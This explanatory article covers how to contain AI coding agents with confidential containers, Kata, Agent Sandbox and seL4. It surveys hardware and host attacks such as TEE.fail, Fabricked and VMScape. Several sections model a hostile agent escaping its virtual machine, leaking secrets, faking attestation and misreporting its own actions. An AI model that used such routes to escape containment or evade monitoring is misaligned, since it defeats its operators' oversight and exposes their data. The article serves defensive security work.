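The guest kernel also needs new protections against its host, because Linux normally trusts the machine it runs on. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, describes work to harden the kernel for confidential guests. The guest has to disable the clock that the host supplies, because it can't trust it. Even stopping safely after an error is difficult, because the host controls the signals that one virtual processor uses to stop another.

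### A compromised host

Suppose an attacker escapes from another guest on the server and takes over the host kernel, which PwnEscape made possible in the laboratory. The attacker now controls the hypervisor, the virtual machine monitors and the Kubernetes programs on that server. An ordinary guest would have no barrier left, but a confidential guest is still protected by the processor, which keeps its private memory encrypted, and by its own checks on what the host sends.

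If the hardware and those checks hold, the attacker cannot read the company's source code or its repository token. This is the main advantage over Firecracker. Confidential Containers assumes a malicious host, so its threat model already includes an attacker who has just escaped from a guest. The threat model excludes hardware side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as timing, and NVIDIA's version also excludes physical attacks.

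The attacker can still read ordinary pods on the server and use any credentials that belong to the host. They can also stop the confidential guest, cut off its network or restart it, since Confidential Containers gives few guarantees about when or in what order workloads run. Trustee would accept each restarted copy as genuine. Restarting a web server does little harm, but a restarted agent might repeat an action such as submitting a change or making a payment.

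Any log the host keeps is now suspect. Logs inside the guest are still accurate, but the attacker can destroy them by deleting the guest. The company therefore has to send them over an encrypted connection to another machine while the agent works. If Trustee runs somewhere other than the host, any log it keeps of the secrets it releases also survives.

### A compromised guest kernel

The result is much worse if the hostile program is inside the enclave. An agent that gains control of the guest kernel controls the whole pod, including the guest helper and the policy that restrained the host. *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* (Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum, 2024), a review by the project's own developers and not an independent audit, states that enclaves do not protect data from an adversary who is already inside.

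The next barrier is the monitor and the hypervisor, as for any virtual machine, and memory encryption does not strengthen it. A confidential guest still sends virtio requests through memory it shares with the host, so a hostile agent can send malformed requests just as it could from an ordinary guest. Encrypting the guest's private memory would not have prevented PwnEscape.

The barrier may be weaker than Firecracker's in one respect. For SEV-SNP and TDX on a company's own servers, the documentation lists only options that use QEMU, the much larger monitor that Dinaburg's agent escaped from. His result does not apply directly here, because how much of QEMU a guest can attack depends on the devices Kata gives it. But an operator who moves an agent from Firecracker to one of these pods gains protection from the host while relying on a larger monitor.

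The agent can read everything in the pod. It can probably also obtain more secrets from Trustee, because attestation covers only the guest's initial state. The company can limit the loss by allowing each pod only a few secrets, or by keeping the repository token with a supervisor outside the pod.

It is harder to find out what the agent did in a confidential container than in an ordinary microVM, because memory encryption blocks honest operators as well as malicious ones. Red Hat has also planned a restrictive default policy for confidential pods, which a developer must override for a given pod before reading its logs. This policy makes sense against a malicious host, but it hinders the investigation of a malicious agent.

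The agent's own logs are no substitute. At the panel in April, Kaiser asked whether anyone could trust a sandboxed agent to report its actions truthfully. Janet Kuo, a Kubernetes maintainer at Google, argued for collecting logs entirely outside the sandbox, without looking at the agent's memory. Such logs can show when a sandbox started and what operations the surrounding system performed for it, but little about what happened inside. *Airlock* tries to overcome this limit by putting the supervisor in a second confidential virtual machine.

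### A compromised attestation service

An attacker who controls Trustee can take its stored keys directly, without breaking into an enclave, and can make it approve any machine regardless of the hardware evidence. No later check catches this. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for the company's own version of the design, lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the threats it does not cover.

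Guests that are already running keep their memory private, because Trustee never has the processor's encryption keys. But this doesn't stop the attacker from using a stolen repository token that works from anywhere. The attacker can also send false material to new guests, such as a public key that makes them accept a malicious container image. If the policy inside the guest names the permitted image by its hash, the guest will still refuse the malicious one. But the host supplies that policy, and only Trustee checks that it is the right one, so an attacker who controls both the host and Trustee can replace it.

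Trustee's logs are unreliable after such a break. Its attestation tokens contain the raw hardware evidence, so an owner who has kept copies elsewhere can check the signatures again. This check would not detect secrets that the attacker released without any evidence. If a company runs Trustee on an ordinary server in the same cluster, one attacker may take over both the host and the attestation service.

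### Use with AI agents

Kata is already used for agents, but most of the information comes from companies that build or sell it, and is better evidence of what they offer than of how well Kata's isolation works. In the OpenInfra Foundation's *Kata Containers 4.0 Cements the Project's Role as the Open Source Standard* (2026), the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group reports that Kata has become the basic sandbox for its AI agents.

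Kata Containers 4.0 came out in July 2026. Its main change is a new version of the host-side software, written in Rust, with a built-in monitor called Dragonball (Vancsa, 2026, *Kata Containers 4.0.0 Brings You a New Rust Runtime*). The old software was in Go, which already prevents many memory errors, so the security gain is probably smaller than it would be for a program written in C. Rust would not have prevented the two policy flaws, which were mistakes about what to permit. Version 4.0 did not include a fix for the second flaw. Huber announced one a month later, for version 4.1.

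Kubernetes now has its own project for running agents, Agent Sandbox, which Google introduced in November 2025 (Kaiser 2025, *Open Collaboration for Secure AI Workloads*). It gives developers a standard way to request an isolated environment, delete it on a schedule and keep a "warm pool" of environments that have already started, so that an agent does not have to wait for a virtual machine to boot. The user chooses how strong the isolation is through one field in the sandbox's description, which can select Kata or gVisor. gVisor puts a kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host's kernel. If the user leaves the field empty, the sandbox uses the cluster's default, which is usually an ordinary container. Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation* still labelled the interface alpha in April 2026.

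Confidential Containers uses the same field, so an operator could in principle use it to request a confidential sandbox. Warm pools would be awkward, because the hash of the configuration file is fixed when the guest starts, possibly before anyone knows which task it will get. Red Hat, which sells a commercial version of Kubernetes called OpenShift, presents confidential containers and Agent Sandbox as separate features. It fully supports confidential containers on customers' own servers, including ones with confidential graphics processors, while its version of Agent Sandbox is a preview.

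In May 2026, Red Hat published a six-layer design for agents. Its rule is that "each layer assumes the one above it has been breached". The table starts with the bottom layer.

| Layer | What it does | Status in May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardened platform | Restricts the privileges of agent pods and the sites they can reach | Available |
| Isolated runtime | Runs each pod in a Kata virtual machine | Available |
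| Process sandbox | Limits the files and sites that each program in a pod can use | Planned |
| Guardrails | Filters the model's inputs and outputs, and controls its tool calls | Available, with the tool gateway in preview |
| Red teaming | Attacks the agent before deployment to find weaknesses | Preview |
| Identity and tracing | Gives each agent its own credentials and records its tool calls | Planned |

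Only some of these layers are barriers. Red teaming finds weaknesses and tracing records events, but neither stops a program from escaping. Under the rule, each layer is also designed to handle a compromise above it but not below it, which is closer to the older principle of hierarchical protection than to NIST's "assume compromised resources". If the platform at the bottom is compromised, the pods above it have no defence. A confidential virtual machine would provide one, but the six layers do not include it.

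In July, Red Hat tested part of the design by running the same coding agent in three pods. One had only Kata, one had only NVIDIA's OpenShell (a process sandbox that filters network traffic leaving the pod), and one had both. Red Hat's engineers tried to send secrets to an outside server and, in a separate attack, to use a known kernel flaw to tamper with files shared by containers on the same host. Kata alone stopped the kernel attack but let the secrets out. OpenShell alone kept the secrets in but didn't stop the kernel attack. The pod with Kata and OpenShell stopped both attacks.

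The result supports using two different mechanisms, but each attack targeted a weakness that only one of them covers, and the engineers did not combine the attacks. The process sandbox depends on the guest's kernel, as Red Hat acknowledges. An agent with a working exploit for that kernel could switch off the filter and send out the secrets without leaving the virtual machine. The kernel attack failed inside the Kata guest, so the test did not cover this case. The next barrier would have been the platform's firewall, which is outside the guest and limits traffic by domain name.

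## TEE.fail and VMScape: attacks on the hardware under every layer

An attacker who takes over a host still cannot read a confidential virtual machine on it if the processor and memory work as their makers describe. Firecracker and Kata rely on the same hardware to keep one guest out of another's memory. Since September 2025, researchers have repeatedly found ways around these protections. Some attacks need physical access to the server's hardware, some need control of the host's software, and one works from inside an ordinary guest. These risks are very different for an operator of AI agents, because an agent can run code but cannot physically open a server.

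### Tapping encrypted memory

The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to the memory modules, the removable boards that hold a server's working memory. Someone with physical access to the server can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its socket and record the encrypted data passing through, but the recording should be useless without the encryption key.

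Current server processors weaken this protection by encrypting deterministically. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext until the key changes, so an observer can tell when a value recurs and sometimes work out what it is. Intel's older SGX enclaves for personal computers avoided this problem by varying the encryption with every write. Intel gave that up on servers to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

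TEE.fail, which researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company announced in October 2025, is the most serious attack of this kind because it works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer built for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The attacker must also control the host's kernel. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

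On an Intel server with every update installed, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that the machine uses to certify its own attestation keys. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that Intel's design leaves such keys in main memory, within an interposer's reach. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang's team recovered signing keys from a cryptographic program inside a confidential virtual machine, but not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. A Zen 5 feature hides a guest's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from a device attached to the memory.

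Two related attacks on older DDR4 memory had come out a few weeks earlier. WireTap, from the same group as TEE.fail, also only observes memory traffic, and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports a similar cost. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a device that interferes with memory addresses, so the attacker can both read and change protected data. According to KU Leuven, it defeats the software fixes that Intel and AMD made after BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team.

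| Attack | Affected servers | Equipment | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, with Intel SGX or TDX, or AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | The server's memory sockets and control of its kernel | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from inside an AMD guest |
| WireTap | DDR4, with Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | The server's memory sockets | An Intel attestation key |
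| Battering RAM | DDR4, with Intel SGX or AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Brief or limited access to the motherboard | The ability to read and write protected memory |

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than one open enclave

An attacker who reads one enclave gets whatever it holds, but with an attestation key they can also get secrets meant for enclaves they have never touched. In the Confidential Containers example, someone with a stolen key can forge the evidence that Trustee checks by filling in the measurements it expects and signing the result. Trustee then encrypts the repository token with a key the attacker supplied and sends it to an ordinary computer with no protected memory.

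The WireTap researchers describe this as masquerading as genuine SGX hardware "while in fact running code in an exposed manner" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Chuang and colleagues tried it on real services, including BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. They also presented an attestation from an NVIDIA graphics processor in a different computer as their own, which let them run a chat interface for a language model outside any enclave while the user's checks still passed.

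A stolen key is also easy to move, because it is a small file. The attacker has to extract it only once, from any genuine machine that the manufacturer still vouches for, and can do so at home on a server they bought. An intruder who has taken over a host in a well-guarded data centre, using software alone, could then answer Trustee's challenge with a key that somebody else extracted elsewhere. Guarding the building protects the memory of the machines inside, but it doesn't stop this attack if the verifier accepts any genuine processor.

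The obvious remedy is for the verifier to check which machine it is connected to. Under Sakurai's proposal, an organisation collects the unique identifier of each processor it owns and signs a certificate for it. The verifier checks the attestation as usual, then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the certificate. An attacker cannot pass this check with a stolen key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. In Sakurai's tests, the extra step took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate it has signed without waiting for the manufacturer.

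Intel and AMD have narrower versions. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner vouch for its SGX and TDX machines, and AMD offers registered cloud providers a signing key that identifies the provider. All of these require trust in whoever guards the hardware, as well as in the hardware itself. They fail if the attacker can reach the organisation's own servers, a case Sakurai leaves out of scope.

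### Attacks from a compromised host

Three papers from 2026 describe attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that need no physical access, only control of the host's software. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker with that control.

AMD relies on the secure processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, to set up guest protection and sign attestation reports. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) shows that a malicious host can misdirect the chip's internal traffic so that the secure processor sets up this protection incorrectly. The host can then read and change a guest's memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) uses a related method to make the secure processor write values of the attacker's choice to memory.

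AMD treated Fabricked as a flaw to fix. Its bulletin *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists firmware updates for four families of EPYC server processors, the first from November 2025, several months before the public announcement. The bulletin rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10 and counts only damage to a guest's integrity, although Schlüter and colleagues report that the host could also read the guest's data. An attestation report includes the firmware version, so a customer can set the verifier to reject any machine without the fix.

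The version check gives little protection on EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. AMD derives each attestation key from a secret in the chip and the firmware version, so an attacker who steals a key from old firmware cannot use it to sign reports for newer firmware. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret itself using only software, which lets an attacker sign reports for any firmware version, including unreleased ones. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware.

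AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, a notice about the first step of the attack, calls that step a legacy attack that firmware has prevented since 2021. The researchers, Shen and Qin, reply that an attacker can reinstall the old firmware, because the mistake is in code that nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory. When they reported the second step in April 2026, AMD answered that it saw no need for action, since the second step depends on the first. Shen and Qin have the better argument, because a host's owner or a sufficiently privileged intruder can bring the old flaw back.

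AMD's later processors have an extra check that blocks the first step. A cautious customer can therefore reject all reports from Milan machines. Sakurai's certificates would not solve this problem, because the forged report would come from a chip that belongs to the cloud provider.

### VMScape: a leak from the monitor to its guest

The attacks described so far concern enclaves. VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, affects ordinary virtual machines, and a program running inside a guest can attempt it.

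To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If the guess was wrong, it discards the work, but traces can remain in the processor's memory caches, and another program can detect them by timing its own memory accesses. The guesses depend on what the processor has run recently. In the Spectre family of attacks, which researchers disclosed in 2018, one program influences the guesses so that another leaves traces of its secrets.

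Processor makers responded by separating branch predictions for guests from those for the host. According to the abstract of the VMScape paper, reprinted in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, this separation was incomplete. It covered the host's kernel but not ordinary programs on the host, including the virtual machine monitor. A hostile guest could therefore read its own monitor's memory. According to Kaspersky, earlier researchers studying such leaks often assumed that the attacker already had malware on the host. VMScape needs only a rented guest and works against unmodified software.

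Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* lists the affected processors as AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5, which include all of AMD's recent server chips, and Intel's older Coffee Lake. The researchers measured a leak of 32 bytes per second from QEMU. PwnEscape leaked about that many bytes with every packet. At VMScape's rate, a gigabyte would take about a year to leak, but an attacker needs much less. OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that the researchers obtained a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes. Such a key is commonly 32 bytes long, so they must have spent most of that time finding it.

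The attack reads the monitor's memory and does not reach directly into a neighbouring guest. The damage depends on what the monitor holds, such as keys for the guest's disk or credentials for the provider's storage system. The published attack targeted QEMU, but Firecracker is also an ordinary program on a Linux host. The jailer's system-call filter would not prevent such a leak, because the attack does not need the monitor to make a forbidden call. A small monitor that holds few secrets still gives the attacker less to find.

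To fix this, the Linux kernel now clears the processor's predictions before control passes from the guest back to the monitor, which typically reduces speed by about 1%. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) states that existing protections are enough and describes which one Linux applies to each family of Intel processors. Confidential virtual machines also limit what such a leak can reveal, because the monitor cannot read their private memory, but the monitor's own keys remain exposed until the host has the new kernel.

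Clearing the predictions stops this leak, but others are likely to follow. AMD's list of security notices, *Security is a Priority*, includes several more on side channels from the first half of 2026, including research on confidential virtual machines from both AMD and Intel. A verified kernel does not automatically prevent these leaks, because a proof that its code is correct may not cover timing.

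### What the makers promise

Neither Intel nor AMD treats TEE.fail as a flaw it has to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation, because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the position it took on WireTap and Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and they expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

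Excluding physical attacks is not new, and it makes some sense for a server in a locked data centre. But cloud providers sell confidential virtual machines to customers who do not want to trust them. These customers are protected from the provider's software and from anyone who hacks it, but they still have to trust the provider's technicians and anyone else who can open the servers. Chuang and colleagues found the widest gap between this threat model and actual use in blockchain networks, some of which let anybody join with their own machine if its attestation is valid. Anyone who rents computing power from strangers to run agents has the same problem.

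Chipmakers sometimes fix issues that fall outside their threat models. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an issue that AMD considered out of scope but fixed as defence in depth. Operators cannot count on such fixes, so their realistic options against physical attacks on current hardware are to guard the servers or keep the most valuable secrets off them.

### What an agent could attempt by itself

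An agent confined to a guest could attempt VMScape on its own if the host lacked the fix and the agent had enough time, which a coding task that runs for hours would provide. Dinaburg's agent tried something similar and failed. Nobody has publicly shown an agent completing such an attack, but the same was true of full virtual machine escapes not long before his test. The kernel update slows the host by only about 1%, so installing it is an easy decision.

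The 2026 attacks on AMD's secure processor need administrator privileges on the host, so an agent would have to escape first. Fabricked also takes effect while the server starts, so an agent would have to restart the host, which stops every guest on it, and then wait for a confidential guest to start there. The attack on Milan also requires replacing firmware. An operator has a good chance of noticing these steps if something outside the host watches for restarts and firmware changes, and can prevent some of them by blocking firmware updates from the host.

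An agent would need a human accomplice to carry out TEE.fail, WireTap or Battering RAM. The accomplice needs physical access to a particular server to read its memory, but can fake a trusted machine using an attestation key extracted from almost any genuine server anywhere. They could send the key to the agent or post it online, and an agent that has taken over a host could then use it without further help. A secure data centre therefore rules out only physical attacks on the operator's own machines.

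### An enclave whose attestation key has leaked

Suppose an attacker controls the host of the company's confidential pod and obtains an attestation key that somebody extracted from an Intel server. The attacker can use the key to sign attestations that Trustee trusts, and so present any computer as an enclave with the right software. They still do not control the genuine enclave, whose private memory remains encrypted.

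The next barrier must not depend on that signature. A list of permitted chips would block the false machine if the leaked key came from a chip outside the list. If the key came from one of the company's own servers, the false machine would pass until the company removed that server's chip from the list. A supervisor outside the pod is a better barrier, provided it does not accept an attestation as sufficient proof of the requester's identity.

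The attacker can request every secret that Trustee would release to the pod, including the key for its container image and the repository token. They cannot directly read the source code the agent is editing inside the genuine enclave, but they could use the token to download the company's copy from the repository. The enclave's intact encryption may therefore protect very little. Short-lived tokens that work for only one repository would reduce the loss.

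Trustee's log survives if it is on a separate machine, but it will show a normal approval. Rechecking the stored signature does not help, because the signature is valid. The best clue is the chip's identifier, which the attacker cannot change without a different key. The company can compare it with the provider's list of machines, or look for one chip that seems to be running in two places at once. It can do this only if it kept the raw evidence and the provider is willing to say which chips it owns.

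## seL4: a proved kernel and a red team that started inside

PwnEscape exploited a mistake in a host kernel with tens of millions of lines of code, which nobody can check completely. In 1981, when designers of secure systems were struggling to verify large kernels that enforced an entire security policy, the computer scientist John Rushby proposed the separation kernel as an alternative. It would only have to make one computer behave like several separate machines joined by a few known cables. Verifying it would mean showing that information cannot travel between those machines by any other route.

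seL4 is a small kernel that a designer can configure in this way. It was the first operating system kernel with a proof of correctness down to its source code, as Heiser, Klein and Andronick (2020) recount in *seL4 in Australia*. Its developers finished that proof in July 2009. Manufacturers now use seL4 in electric cars and military systems, but it is rare on the kind of server that runs AI agents.

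### Permissions, drivers and monitors

seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable permission to use one particular object in particular ways, such as reading a page of memory or sending messages over a channel. The kernel stores all capabilities itself, so a program can use the ones it has but cannot invent new ones. It can give another program a copy with the same or fewer rights, and revoke the copy later. A program on seL4 starts with only the permissions that its creator gave it.

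Heiser (2026) argues in *seL4* that this prevents "confused deputy" attacks, in which a program tricks a more privileged one into misusing its access. The benefit for agents is limited because the repository token from the earlier examples is not an seL4 capability, and a supervisor that holds the token can still be persuaded to approve a harmful change.

File systems, network software and device drivers run outside the kernel as unprivileged programs, each in its own compartment. In LionsOS, an operating system that the University of New South Wales (UNSW) is building on seL4, the driver for one network controller has 569 lines of code, compared with 4,775 in Linux. If nobody has written a LionsOS driver for a device, the system can run the Linux driver in a separate virtual machine.

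Virtual machine monitors on seL4 are also unprivileged, and each guest has its own. Heiser therefore leaves the monitor out of the trusted computing base for isolation between guests. Firecracker's jailer has a similar aim, but the monitor it confines runs on Linux, a much larger kernel than seL4, which has 10,000 to 12,000 lines. On seL4, a flaw like the one behind PwnEscape would be in the compartment that handles network traffic. An attacker who took over that compartment could read or alter its unencrypted traffic, but would still have to defeat seL4 to read another guest's memory.

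### The chain of proofs

The proofs start from a specification, a mathematical description of how the kernel should respond to each request. The central proof, functional correctness, shows that the kernel's C code does only what the specification allows, by matching every step the code can take to a step in the specification. The proof rules out whole classes of errors, including buffer overflows and crashes, in the code it covers.

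A compiler translates seL4's C code into machine code that a processor can run. This compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably contains bugs. A second proof therefore compares the machine code with the meaning the first proof gave to the C code. If the two match, nobody needs to trust the compiler.

A correct implementation of a bad specification would still be insecure. Further proofs show that the specification enforces integrity (a program cannot change data without permission), confidentiality (it cannot learn data without permission) and availability (it cannot interfere with resources reserved for others). The functional correctness proof extends these results to the C code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues described the whole chain of proofs in 2014, along with a tool that sets up the compartments automatically from a written plan.

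### Noninterference

The confidentiality proof rests on a property called noninterference, which means that changing a secret must not change anything an unauthorised observer can see. For example, suppose two identical machines each have one public and one private register (a register holds a single number). Both public registers start at 5, while the private register starts at 0 on machine A and 1 on machine B. The same instruction then runs on both machines.

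| Instruction | Machine A afterwards | Machine B afterwards | Does the secret leak? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add the public number to the private one | Public 5, private 5 | Public 5, private 6 | No, the public registers still match |
| Add 1 to the public number if the private one is 0 | Public 6, private 0 | Public 5, private 1 | Yes, the public registers now differ |

The second instruction never copies the secret, but anyone who reads the public register can work out whether the secret was 0. To have noninterference, a system must pass this test for every possible pair of secrets. If *s* and *t* are any two states of the machine, the condition for a single step is:

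public(*s*) = public(*t*) implies public(step(*s*)) = public(step(*t*))

If each step preserves the match, a run of any length does too. A proof covers every pair of states, which are too many to test.

For seL4, the observer is a compartment, and the secrets are the contents of every compartment that has no permitted route to it. Data sent along a permitted channel does not count as a leak. If the agent's compartment is allowed to send messages to the network driver, the agent can send the company's source code through that channel without violating the theorem.

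The definition also doesn't cover timing unless the observer's view includes a clock. An instruction that waits a number of seconds equal to the private number would pass the test in the table, because both public registers would stay at 5, but anyone who timed it could learn the private number.

### Cost and coverage

The first proof of functional correctness took 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools. It needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, and the full set of proofs has since passed a million lines. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as large takes about four times the work. This made proving Linux correct by the same methods hopeless.

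Each proof applies only to particular processors and settings. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later results from its *seL4 News*, which reported in the second half of 2026 that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm was complete.

| Verified configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Supports guest virtual machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
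| 32-bit Arm, without virtualisation | Proved | Proved | No |
| 32-bit Arm, with virtualisation | Proved | Not proved | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Proved | Proved | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Proved | Proved | No |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Proved | Not proved | No |

An operator running agents in Linux guests needs both of the last two columns, and only 64-bit Arm has both. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), extending the security proofs to 64-bit Arm meant covering the virtual processors that guests use. This made the proof harder because a virtual processor's contents can stay in physical registers when the kernel switches from one guest to another.

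The machine-code proof covers 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, according to *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW group that created the kernel. So an operator on 64-bit Arm still has to trust the compiler. All the proofs assume seL4 runs on a single processor core, while a cloud server has dozens. Work is under way on a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. The verified hypervisor that AWS uses on its Arm servers is a different program with its own proofs.

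### What the proofs assume

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the theorems to apply. The processor must work as specified, which the attacks in the previous section show an operator cannot take for granted. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm must be correct, as must the code that manages the processor's caches. So must about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, because the proof begins only after the kernel has loaded.

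The proof's assumptions about devices are more awkward. Many network cards and disk controllers can read and write memory without going through the processor, so a hostile driver could tell one to overwrite the kernel. The usual defence is an IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory each device can reach. Heiser relies on it when he says a captured driver cannot compromise the rest of the system, but no verified configuration covers the IOMMU. A designer who isolates an untrusted network driver is therefore relying partly on code outside the proof, unless the driver is verified too.

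The person who sets up the system also has to get the permissions right, because the integrity theorem assumes that isolated compartments have no write access to each other. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes the automatic set-up tool as a way to avoid permission mistakes, since in some configurations a proof shows that the running system matches the written plan.

The same page reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Flaws elsewhere in the kernel are another matter. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), from July, describes three that bear on isolation:

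- A fault in cache handling let a program with enough control over memory crash the whole machine on 32-bit Arm. It affected a verified configuration, because the proof assumes that cache handling is correct. The crash stopped every compartment, and no other layer on the machine could prevent that.
- A fault in switching between guests on Arm let one guest interfere with a single register belonging to another. This also affected verified configurations. The damage was limited to that register.
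- On x86, a guest working with its own monitor could run code inside the kernel, which gave it control of the machine. This affected only an unverified configuration. A guest could not do it alone, so the monitor was still a barrier, but an attacker who had already captured the monitor faced no other.

The third flaw is the most relevant to agents, because most servers use x86 processors and nobody has proved seL4's support for guests on them. An operator who installed seL4 on such a server and advertised a "verified kernel" would have been exposed to the kind of escape that the proof is meant to rule out.

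The next release, 17.0.0, fixed more issues in unverified settings and in code that the proofs don't cover. Anthropic had reported several of them. Attackers can search the same code, and they can use the proofs to decide which parts of the kernel to skip.

### Leaks through timing

The confidentiality proof does not cover timing, so it would not rule out a leak like VMScape. The proposed remedy is time protection, which aims to stop one compartment from affecting how long another's work takes. Ge, Yarom and colleagues built it into seL4 and tested it on Arm and x86 processors (*Time Protection*, 2018).

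The kernel divides the large shared caches so that each compartment uses its own part. The smaller caches and the branch predictor inside each core cannot be divided, so the kernel clears them before another compartment runs. Clearing takes a variable amount of time, which could leak information, so the kernel waits until a fixed moment before continuing. Linux's fix for VMScape does only a small part of this.

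Time protection worked in these tests where the hardware allowed it. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that the processors lacked instructions to clear many of the small structures, so some leaks were impossible to close. On x86, clearing the innermost cache required clearing every level, which is slow. UNSW and ETH Zurich have since built a RISC-V processor with the missing features, including one instruction that clears a core's hidden state and waits for a set time.

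The proof that seL4 enforces time protection is unfinished. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, a talk from September 2026, Sison reported that the original plan had broken existing proofs in more than 685 places, even after the team had repaired some. That plan required the specification to keep a changing record of every memory address the kernel touched, but many older proofs depended on nothing changing at those points. Under the new plan, the team proves that the kernel's references stay within a fixed set of addresses. This avoids most of the breakage, but the team was still working through the specification and had not yet extended the result to the C code.

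Even a one-way channel can leak information from the reader back to the writer. If one compartment writes to shared memory and another only reads it, reading changes what is in the cache, and the writer can detect this by timing its own accesses. A UNSW prototype avoids the problem by copying the data between separate areas of memory. An agent's channel to its supervisor would need similar protection if the supervisor held a secret that was valuable even when leaked slowly.

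### Proofs written with AI

AI agents have greatly reduced the labour of proving a kernel correct. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, an MIT teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days, including building the verification framework. If both authors had done nothing else in that time, the work would total a little over half a person-year, compared with 11 person-years for seL4's first proof.

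The two projects prove different things, so the ratio is only a rough guide. In some ways the xv6 proof goes further. It covers several cores running at once, the boot code, the assembly code and a disk controller that writes directly to memory, all of which seL4's proofs leave as assumptions or exclude. xv6 also has a file system and was not designed for verification. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of the RISC-V processor.

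But the xv6 proof does not establish noninterference, the property an operator would want between two customers' agents. It also does not show that the system keeps making progress, so a kernel that stopped responding could still satisfy the theorem.

The agents wrote about 1.6 million lines of proof, roughly 240 for each line of the kernel. That is about ten times the ratio in seL4's first proof. Nobody has to read these lines, because a small, trusted program checks them, and a proof that passes is valid even if the agent that wrote it is untrustworthy. People still have to read the theorem and decide whether it guarantees what they need. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also designed the overall approach and many of the intermediate steps, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

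RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that Claude wrote machine-checked proofs for parts of 123 open-source libraries and found hundreds of hidden bugs. Each proof shows only that certain functions will not crash under stated conditions. Even such limited proofs could be useful for the code around a verified kernel, including drivers, monitors and supervisors.

Sison notes that developers who verify a program running on seL4 assume that each system call behaves as the manual describes, and that nobody had yet proved this from the kernel's specification. The UNSW group had nearly finished proving the first cases. Until that work is complete, a proof about a supervisor would have to assume part of the kernel's behaviour.

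### The red team in the helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the approach with attackers who began inside the system. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a 2018 paper by seL4's developers in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the work. In 2013 a red team of professional penetration testers compromised the helicopter's original software and could have crashed it or flown it wherever they liked.

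Engineers then rebuilt the mission computer on seL4. They ran existing Linux software in virtual machines rather than rewriting everything, and put the camera software in a compartment separate from the functions the flight depended on.

In a second test in the summer of 2015, DARPA gave the red team access to one compartment from the start. *Quanta Magazine* reported in 2016 that the attackers had six weeks and more access than a real intruder could expect. They targeted the flight-control computer but failed to break out of their compartment or disrupt the aircraft.

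In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety.

Few other tests have assumed a compromise so directly. In most penetration tests, the attackers spend much of their time getting in, and if they fail, it may only mean that the outermost barrier held. Here the organisers let the red team start inside that barrier and tested the next one. A red team had already defeated the same aircraft in 2013, which provides a useful comparison. But the engineers changed the architecture as well as the kernel, so the exercise cannot show how much of the benefit came from the proof and how much from dividing the software into compartments.

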